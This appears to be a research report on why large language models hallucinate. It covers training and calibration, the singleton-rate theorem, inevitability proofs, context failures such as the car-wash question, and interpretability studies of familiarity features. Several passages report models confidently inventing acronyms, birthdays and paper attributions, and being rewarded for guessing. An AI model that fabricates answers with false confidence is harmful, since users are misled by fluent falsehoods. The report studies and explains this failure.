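# Why large language models hallucinate, and what their failures with context show about understanding meaning

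## What hallucination and context mean here

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on them. The models write fluently and are often correct, but two kinds of failure persist. A model sometimes states a falsehood as fluently as a fact, which researchers call hallucination. It also sometimes gives an answer that would suit most people asking that question but doesn't suit the person who asked it.

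Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example of a falsehood in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked three popular assistants what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong, as the initials are used by the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the answers included "I don't know" or a question about where the letters came from.

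The other failure became famous in February 2026. A user of the social network Mastodon told four assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five gave the right answer across repeated trials.

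Checking a reference book would show that the PGGB answers are wrong, but it would not help with the car wash, because every sentence of the bad reply may be true. 50 metres is a short walk, and driving that far does waste fuel. This second kind of failure is a context-stripped answer, which may be true in general but ignores facts of the situation that change what the person means or needs.

### How a model produces an answer

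Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed list rather than letters or whole words. This makes counting letters harder, but not impossible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. When asked how many Ds the word contains, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

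Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next. A separate rule then picks one. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the rule may always take the most probable token or draw at random among the likely ones, so the same question can yield different answers. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

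The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. This procedure doesn't label sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary, points out that training gives the model only positive examples of fluent language. Even a corpus without errors leads to some minimum rate of false output, for statistical reasons that birthdays illustrate.

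Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model good answers to imitate, then reward it for answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic test. Lin stresses that this stage changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than filtering the output of an unchanged model. The weights then stay fixed during ordinary conversations.

Calibration is the match between the probability a model gives to its answers and how often they are right. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. Someone who forecasts 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are almost useless because they don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

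Pretraining pushes a model towards a form of calibration, and the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a short argument why. Suppose the model gave systematically too little probability to the texts it rates as likely. Raising all those probabilities in proportion would then lower the total penalty, so training would not yet have reached its minimum. Post-training can undo this calibration. OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4 showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Newer models are still overconfident on hard questions. Kalai and colleagues gave factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and explained the scoring in the prompt. On terms equivalent to gaining one point for a right answer and losing three or nine for a wrong one, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had left every question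 blank.

A model abstains when it leaves a question blank, says it does not know, or asks for missing information. Abstention complicates every published hallucination rate, because the rate can be calculated over all questions or only over those the model attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 26% of all questions, or 54% of those it attempted. The older o4-mini abstained on only 1%, so its two rates are almost the same, at 75% and 76%. Comparisons between models are meaningful only when their rates are calculated the same way.

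### Errors against the text and errors against the world

In this report, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is either false or not supported by the source it was given. The definition has two parts because researchers have used the word in both senses. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace its use for language models to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on automatic summarization then applied it to any passage in a summary that the source document did not support, even a true one. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word came to mean fluent content that is factually wrong.

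An intrinsic error contradicts the text that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019. An extrinsic error contradicts reality. The paper's example is the claim that "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885". No such animal existed, so the claim is also a fabrication, a hallucination that invents something.

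A statement can be true but unfaithful to the supplied text, or the reverse. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is correct. That answer is a mistake if the user wants a summary of the document, which should include its errors, but not if the user wants to know about Google.

Researchers use "extrinsic" in different ways, which matters when comparing their numbers. In the older scheme that Liu and colleagues describe, a statement is extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it, so it may well be true. In the HalluLens benchmark, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), a statement is extrinsic if the model's training data do not support it. A correct fact that a model adds to a summary is therefore an extrinsic hallucination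 under the first definition but may not be a hallucination under the second. It is simplest to keep "extrinsic" for statements that conflict with facts about the world, and to treat an unsupported addition as a hallucination whenever the task was to report a source.

Liu and colleagues would resolve the confusion by requiring every test to specify which world counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Their opening example shows why this helps. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would probably call this a hallucination, while one who studies general question answering would not. The scheme also leaves room for errors, such as planning errors, that can occur even when the model's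 picture of the world is correct. The advice to walk to the car wash looks more like one of these.

### The dispute over the word

Some researchers dislike the term "hallucination" because it comes from human perception. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make this objection in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. When Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, his perception, which normally connects him to the world, has misfired. They argue that a language model has no such faculty to misfire, since it is built to produce humanlike text, without checking whether the text is true. They prefer "bullshit" in the sense used by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that bullshitters, unlike liars, don't care whether what they say is true. On this view, even a model's correct output is bullshit. They also worry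 that a word that suggests a mind can draw blame away from the people who build and use the system.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply on a Springer Nature community site, objects that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents and that a language model is not one. This probably doesn't defeat Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument, because they require only a lack of concern for truth, and a program that cannot care meets that condition.

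The empirical half of their argument is weaker. They see little reason to link a model's output to any internal representation of the world, yet the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues cites work showing that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is correct. Lin adds that the training objective does not determine what a finished product can do, since post-training changes the model and developers can connect it to search engines and other tools. The word "bullshit" also has a practical drawback if it applies equally to true and false outputs, because it then can't be used to identify the errors that need to be counted.

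"Confabulation" is a milder alternative. Clinicians use it for patients who fill gaps in memory with invented details without meaning to deceive. It suits the PGGB answers well, and Kalai and colleagues write of "confabulated acronyms". It fits intrinsic errors less well, because the correct information was in the model's input and there was no gap to fill. "Hallucination" remains the standard term, and it is usable as long as readers don't take it as a theory of machine perception.

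### Three senses of context

"Context" causes at least as much trouble, because engineers and linguists use it for different things.

In engineering, "context" usually means the text in the context window, which is everything the model can read while producing an answer: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the product has fetched. A window can be too small. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model could use only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Today's windows are much longer, but they still hold only text and other data that somebody put there. For instance, a user's stored profile affects the answer only if the product copies it into the window.

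Linguists more often use "context" to mean the situation of the speaker and hearer: who is talking to whom, when, where and why. The letters PGGB may stand for one thing on a film set and another in a laboratory, so a careful human assistant would ask where the questioner had seen them.

The remaining sense is the background knowledge that speakers leave out because their hearers share it. For example, people asking about a car wash don't mention that the car has to be there. Readers of the Mastodon post connected this with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They used the term for the difficulty of getting a program to identify which unstated facts matter.

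Pragmatics is the study of how context makes a speaker's meaning differ from the literal meaning of the sentence. Suppose a dinner guest asks when the last bus leaves, and the host replies, "We have a spare room." Taken literally, the reply is about the house. The guest understands it as an invitation to stay the night because of the hour, the purpose of the question and common knowledge about spare rooms.

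Shared background is hard to test for, because a model can give the right answer without using it. A model that habitually chooses the cautious option will recommend driving to the car wash to wash a car, but will also recommend driving there to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differ by a word or two, such as "couch" and "lamp" in a question whose answer depends on the object's weight. Human raters chose the action that the hidden constraint requires in 96.5% of ratings when the constraint applied, and in 9.8% when it did not. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it acted on an absent one in 18% of trials, compared with 31% for GPT-5.4. The human figures somewhat overstate human accuracy, because the same ratings determined which pairs entered the test.

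The same researchers tested seven models whose weights are public, varying the distance to the car wash. In six of them, "walk" was the preferred answer at short distances, and "drive" overtook it only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although the car has to be there at any distance. The hidden requirement did push these models towards driving, but as one consideration among several, whereas a person would treat it as decisive.

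Models often fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,145 requests that common sense rules out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, each surrounded by figures that invite calculation. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the obstacle and declined to proceed in 54.8% of cases. The researchers kept items that had made a model fail, so this rate is a poor guide to how often such errors occur in everyday use. GLM-5.1 pointed out the obstacle but carried out the request anyway in 44.0% of cases. When the researchers dropped the original framing and asked about the obstacle again, models could often supply the relevant common sense.

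### The claim in three parts

Situated understanding means working out what words mean or require based on the speaker, the time, the place, the purpose and shared knowledge. A mechanical check is a test that accepts or rejects an output without human judgment, as a compiler does with a program. The idea that model errors reveal something about meaning contrasts the two, and it contains three claims that can be true or false independently.

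One claim is that the errors have identifiable causes in the training data, the scoring or the workings of the model. The best evidence for a cause comes from changing the supposed cause and checking whether the error rate changes. This claim could be true even if context played no part in the errors. For example, a model can give a wrong birthday because the correct one appears nowhere in its training data.

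Another claim is that errors concentrate in tasks that need situated understanding and are rarer where a mechanical check is available. Because this claim is about frequencies, anecdotes cannot establish it. Testing it requires comparable models, tasks of comparable difficulty, and error rates with the same denominator.

The most ambitious claim is that such a concentration, if it exists, reveals a limit in how models interpret meaning. That depends partly on what meaning is, which philosophers dispute. A gap between tasks might also reflect differences in training. Developers can train a model on a huge number of automatically graded attempts when a program can check the output, as a compiler does with code, but no compiler can check advice about a car wash. Models might therefore do better on the first kind of task because they had more graded practice at it.

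## Birthdays: why models trained on true text still err

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Their theory, which appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in Nature in April 2026, shows that pretraining would lead to errors like these even if every sentence in the corpus were true.

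The claim that models trained on true text still err needs a proof, because some models never err. A program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no mistakes, and neither does one that outputs random passages from an error-free corpus. Both do badly at the goal of pretraining, which is to give each text the probability with which it occurs. A model that matched those probabilities perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. The theory is about models that fit the probabilities well after training on a large but finite sample.

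A program that predicts text well can still write false sentences, even ordinary ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the example of a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that makes up whole sentences of this kind will almost always produce false ones, however natural they sound.

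### From writing to judging

The proof connects generating text to judging whether text is valid. Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into V, the valid texts, and E, the errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The trained model has its own distribution, q, and its error rate is the total probability q gives to E.

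The judging task is to answer "Is it valid?" about one text at a time. Half of the test consists of valid texts, drawn according to p, and the other half consists of errors, each equally likely. Any language model can be used as the judge. If q(x) is the probability the model assigns to a text x, and |E| is the number of errors, the judge accepts x when q(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The threshold is 1/|E| because that is the probability of each text in the error half of the test.

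The theorem relates the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability the training distribution gives them.

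Each error the judge accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model must produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, or the judge would have rejected it. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's misclassification rate.

Now suppose the judge rejects some valid texts. Their share of the test is half their share of the training distribution, so the factor of 2 appears here as well. The total probability the model gives to all rejected texts must be within δ of their total in the training distribution. Very little of it, at most |V|/|E|, can fall on valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and the model gives each rejected text at most 1/|E|. The remaining probability falls on errors.

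Pretraining keeps δ small because, as the introduction to calibration explained, if the accepted texts had too little probability overall, scaling up their probabilities would lower the training penalty. δ equals the rate, ignoring its sign, at which the penalty changes as this scaling begins, so it is zero once no such scaling helps. Keeping δ small is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would satisfy it and still be useless. It is also easy to check by comparing the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of the model's own outputs above it.

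### One birthday in numbers

Ignoring leap years, a person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Suppose the training distribution always gives the right date for this person, but the model's training sample contains none of those texts. The valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid answers to errors, |V|/|E|, is 2/364, or about 0.5%, and the judge's threshold is 1/364.

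A model with no information might give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold, so the judge rejects every date, including the correct one, which makes up half of the test. The judge's misclassification rate is therefore 50%, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 99.5% for the model. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

| What the model does | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
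|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its guesses over all 365 dates | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | none | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 50.1% | 1 | none | 100% |

A model that always abstains makes no errors, even if it has no information about the birthday. It puts all its probability on an answer that never occurs in the training text, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. A model that always gives the same wrong date has the same δ but is always wrong, which shows that the theorem gives a minimum error rate and not an estimate.

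### Facts that appear once

A real model's training data includes some people's birthdays but not others. To calculate an overall error rate, Kalai and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that each person's birthday is random and independent, so a name gives no clue to the date. Each of N training examples concerns one person and contains either their birthday or an abstention. A person whose birthday appears in exactly one example is a singleton, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N.

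The singleton rate is the number of people whose birthday is mentioned exactly once, divided by the total number of birthday mentions rather than the number of people. If 20 celebrities have 40 mentions each and 200 other people have one each, there are 1,000 mentions in total. The singleton rate is then 200/1,000, or 20%, even though 91% of the people are singletons.

The singleton rate estimates the chance that the next mention will be of someone new, which nobody can count directly. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. Alan Turing devised the estimate and I. J. Good published it in 1953. To see why it works, we can remove one of the 1,000 mentions at random and treat it as the next to arrive. The person it names is missing from the other 999 only if that person is a singleton, which is true for 200 of the 1,000 mentions. With a million mentions, a guarantee in the supplement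 by Kalai and colleagues puts the estimate within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value, with 99% confidence.

For people whose dates the model has never seen, the judge does no better than a coin toss. The model's probabilities cannot depend on dates that were missing from its training data, so one can imagine chance picking those dates after training is over. Whatever the judge accepts or rejects, on average it will be wrong half the time. Twice one half is one, so the theorem turns the entire missing mass into errors. For birthdays the full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

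error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The paper's best-known figure is that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data. How close the minimum is to 20% depends on the amount of data. With no miscalibration, the formula gives a minimum of 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million, because the allowance for sampling noise subtracts almost 12 points.

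Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate, with a billion examples, is at most 20.0%, so a calibrated model can come close to the minimum. Their model remembers every date it has seen, including those that appeared once, and errs only on people whose dates it has never seen. The number of singletons indicates how much is missing from the training data, but the model need not get the singletons themselves wrong.

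The same construction shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. When this model is asked about an unfamiliar person, it abstains exactly as often as writers do for that person in the training text. If they abstain one time in ten, so does the model, and it guesses the other nine times. Calibration makes the model match how often writers admit ignorance, but a reliable assistant would have to abstain when it hasn't learned the answer.

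The bound does not force errors about capital cities, because each one appears many times in the training data. Their singleton rate is zero, so the formula gives no minimum. It does not force spelling errors either, because spelling has regularities that a model can learn. A good model can reject "Greatings" without having seen that mistake, so its misclassification rate is low. Kalai and Vempala call facts "systematic" if their truth follows from rules, as with 572 < 120,523, and "arbitrary" if it does not. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977, as an example of an arbitrary fact. No rule determines that year, so a model can learn it only by encountering it.

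### A test on small models

The theory predicts that errors should rise with the share of facts that appear once in the training data, which can be tested by controlling that data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this with film facts from the IMDb database, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They used bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before. Each model was trained on 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 more. As the once-seen share went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate, measured over all generated statements, rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A rate of 50% is compatible with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

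They then trained T5-small, a small neural language model, on invented biographies and deliberately disrupted its calibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times each near the end of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Repetition made the model overconfident about things it had learned, so its output drew less often on facts it had barely seen. This supports the causal claim better than a correlation would, because the share of facts seen only once stayed fixed while the calibration changed.

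The size of the benefit probably doesn't carry over to today's assistants. In two versions of GPT-2, repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8% to 10%. All the models were small and several years old. The journal lists Kalai and Vempala as the paper's reviewers, so independent replication would be useful.

The experiment does bear on the standard practice of removing duplicate documents from training data, though. Developers do this partly so that models generalise better instead of memorising, and it also means that models see more facts only once. Miao and Kearns argue that some duplication could be worthwhile, but warn that a model might then bring up the repeated facts too often.

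### When the model is too poor for the pattern

Birthdays are hard to predict because they follow no pattern. A model can also err when a pattern exists but the model cannot represent it or has failed to learn it. Kalai and colleagues analyze this case by asking how well the best model in a family could tell valid texts from errors. If even that model often confuses the two, every model in the family must generate errors, however much data it is trained on.

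The simplest example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, so it cannot use "She" or "He" at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" later on. If the two openings are equally common, the theorem for multiple-choice questions gives an error rate of at least one half. A longer context window would reduce the error, but more training examples would not.

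Letter counting also belongs here because it follows a simple rule. When Kalai and colleagues asked models to count letters in "DEEPSEEK" in May 2025, Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly as DeepSeek-V3, with answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly, which suggests that the problem was the model and not a lack of data. The four leading models the same researchers tested in 2026 all write out intermediate steps, so simple letter counting is probably now a weakness mainly of models that answer immediately.

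The once-seen result can't fully explain fabrication, even for facts. Models are notorious for fabricating references to books and articles, yet the singleton rate for titles should be low. Authors want readers to find their work, so most titles appear several times, on personal pages, in indexes and in other people's bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a network has to store titles alongside everything else it has learned. A database built from the same text would not have this problem.

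The 2025 preprint lists other causes. Training text contains falsehoods, and models repeat some of them. Some problems are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key. A question may also be unlike those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues think some models may get "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong for this reason.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

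In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the stronger claim that no amount of data or choice of architecture can remove hallucination. They define the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates, by their definition, if at every stage of its training it disagrees with this function on at least one input.

Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century. They list models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, which could include every model that runs in polynomial time, and all possible prompts s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s output and the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s output, continuing this way for each pair, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each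 prompt sᵢ instead differs from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts.

The proof is logically sound, but it explains little about why models get birthdays wrong. It constructs a truth that contradicts every listed model, and nothing suggests that ordinary facts are arranged in this way. The argument is stronger for tasks that take too long to compute. Listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so a model whose running time grows more slowly must fail once n is large enough. The model could still decline to answer, and Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also exempt systems that consult outside sources such as databases, because these systems receive information about the truth beyond their training examples.

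Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a model can fail on infinitely many prompts and still fail in only a negligible share of use. If a model failed on every prompt longer than a million words and on no others, it would fail on infinitely many prompts, but almost nobody would notice. They prove that, whatever the correct answers are, enough good training data can make the probability of error arbitrarily small, provided the developers know something about how long prompts tend to be.

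However, "enough" may be an enormous amount. The proof assumes no pattern in the truth, so a model might need to see the answer to almost every prompt people are likely to enter. This fits the once-seen result, because the missing mass shrinks as the data cover more of what people ask. Neither theorem guarantees that real corpora will cover that much.

Another argument concerns the balance between correctness and variety. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe a game in which an adversary picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of strings, from a list that the player knows. The adversary reveals its strings one by one. At each step the player must produce a string that has not yet appeared, and the player succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language. They prove that a strategy exists that always succeeds,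 even though in many such games the player can never identify the language.

This is good news about validity, but the successful strategy may cover only a small part of the language. Suppose the language could be all whole numbers, only the even numbers, or only the multiples of four, and the examples so far are 4, 12 and 20. Multiples of four are valid in all three cases. Offering 6 would cover more of the language in the first two cases but would be an error in the third.

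Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most collections of languages, a model cannot become able to produce every unseen valid string without also hallucinating invalid ones. Their result covers a large class of models that includes next-token predictors. They note that a model whose only output is "I am a language model" never hallucinates.

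Later work has softened the conflict. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) found the tension under every formal definition of breadth in the earlier papers, but those definitions are demanding. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that a player can stay valid while covering a positive fraction of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 there was a strategy that covers at least half of the language for any countable list of languages. No strategy can guarantee more, because the player is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, and these may make up the other half. The same paper also measures errors as a share of all steps. A player who errs at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many mistakes but has a long-run hallucination rate of zero. Suzuki and colleagues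 make a similar point about prompts.

Kalavasis and colleagues also found that validity and full breadth are both possible for any countable list of languages if the player also sees strings that do not belong to the target language. Pretraining supplies only text that people wrote, but post-training can supply these negative examples because it marks some answers as wrong.

### What abstention changes

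Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a system made of a calculator and a database of questions with known answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it never hallucinates. People don't write like that, so the system is badly calibrated as a model of language, which makes it consistent with their theorem.

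That machine is enough to refute a claim about every possible system, but it is less reassuring about useful ones, because few people would use an assistant that declined most questions. A useful assistant has to answer the questions it can get right and abstain on the rest, which requires some internal signal that separates the two.

The theorem's inequality holds for any model, but it forces errors only when δ is small. Pretraining normally makes δ small because its objective pushes δ towards zero, but post-training can make δ large. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a model still invents birthdays after post-training. Kalai and colleagues propose a further cause, which is that popular tests reward guessing.

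### Questions with missing context

The once-seen result concerns facts, and it doesn't by itself explain why a model misreads a situation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their 2025 preprint, under the name "latent context". In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. The answer may be entirely true, and is wrong only because of what the user meant. In the theorem, an answer's validity depends only on the prompt and response. The PGGB question has this problem too.

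The advice to walk to the car wash is a different case. The user says in the prompt that they want to wash the car, so a judge could class "walk" as an error without any hidden information, and the general theorem would apply. But the theorem would show only that a calibrated model that cannot tell good advice from bad will sometimes give bad advice, not why it cannot tell them apart. The singleton rate doesn't explain this either, since the fact that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there is neither arbitrary nor rare.

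## Unfamiliar names: how a model decides whether it knows

Researchers have found signals inside several models that could help a model decide when not to answer, mostly by comparing questions about famous names with questions about obscure or invented ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, processed two such questions. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". Asked the same about Michael Batkin, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

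The researchers also removed the chat format and had the model continue a plain sentence about the sport Batkin plays. It wrote "Pickleball" and described the game. Pretraining rewards such a guess because text of that form usually continues with the name of a sport. Post-training must therefore have added something that prevents the guess in conversation.

### Features, graphs and steering

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which successive layers update. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes the information at each token. The numbers are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express these numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable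 concept, such as Texas, and researchers label them by reading the passages that activate them.

An attribution graph maps how features affect one another on a single prompt, ending at the output token. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to raise the probability of "Austin".

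The graph describes a substitute network built from features, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers can test it by turning features up or down in the original model while it runs (steering) and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

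These graphs cover only a small part of the model's behaviour. The researchers found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even a successful graph captures only a fraction of the mechanism. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another.

### Two names, one pathway

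On the Batkin question, features related to sport raised the probability of naming a sport, but a group labelled "can't answer" had a stronger effect and made an apology more likely. The "can't answer" features get input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so declining seems to be this model's default. Anthropic calls this result counter-intuitive in its plain-language summary. Batkin's name also activated "unfamiliar name" features, which further raised the probability of an apology.

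Jordan's name activated features specific to him, which activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, so the model could name a sport.

Steering mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. When they turned the features down, it sometimes answered the Jordan question with words such as "Hypothetical". However, turning up the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Most effects also required much stronger activity than the features show on their own, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

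The pathway can explain one kind of hallucination. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. On the Karpathy question, some known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

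In this error, false familiarity, the model has learned the name but not the requested fact, and the name alone weakens its tendency to decline. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model may be making a plausible guess about what it has learned, based on who the question is about. That guess would often be right, since a person mentioned often in the training text is probably mentioned alongside many facts, but it would be wrong for an obscure fact about a famous person. The steering experiment supports this explanation, but it covers only one natural hallucination in one model.

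Not every model declines to answer by default. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that Bielik models answered "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 answers. Yet simple statistics of their internal activity separated familiar from unfamiliar entities with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar entity scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), some models often answered "unknown" when asked about obscure people, while others always wrote a confident biography. A familiarity signal may therefore be common even in models whose post-training has not taught them to decline.

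### Whether the signal controls the answer

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B (8B means eight billion weights). They asked the models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they looked for features that were active on only one of the two groups, whatever the type of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, a known-entity feature was active on "12 Angry Men" and an unknown-entity feature on "20 Angry Men".

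They then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities while adding the unknown-entity feature, at about twice the strength of the model's total activity at that point. The model declined almost every question. When they altered the weights so that no component could write to this feature, the model refused far less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from the pretrained version of the model, which suggests post-training reused an existing signal.

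Steering this strong shows that a feature can change the output, but not that the model normally relies on it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether it does, using the same Gemma 2 2B features. When they reproduced the steering result, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unknown entities, up from 33%. But when they set the unknown-entity feature near the top of its natural range, the increase was only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

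They also matched questions about known and unknown entities and copied the feature's natural value from one to the other. Copying the "unknown" value into a question about a known entity reproduced only 12% of the usual difference in abstention, again within the range of chance. A similar edit to a signal for refusing instructions raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect an effect. This one feature tracks familiarity, but the decision to decline seems to depend mostly on something else.

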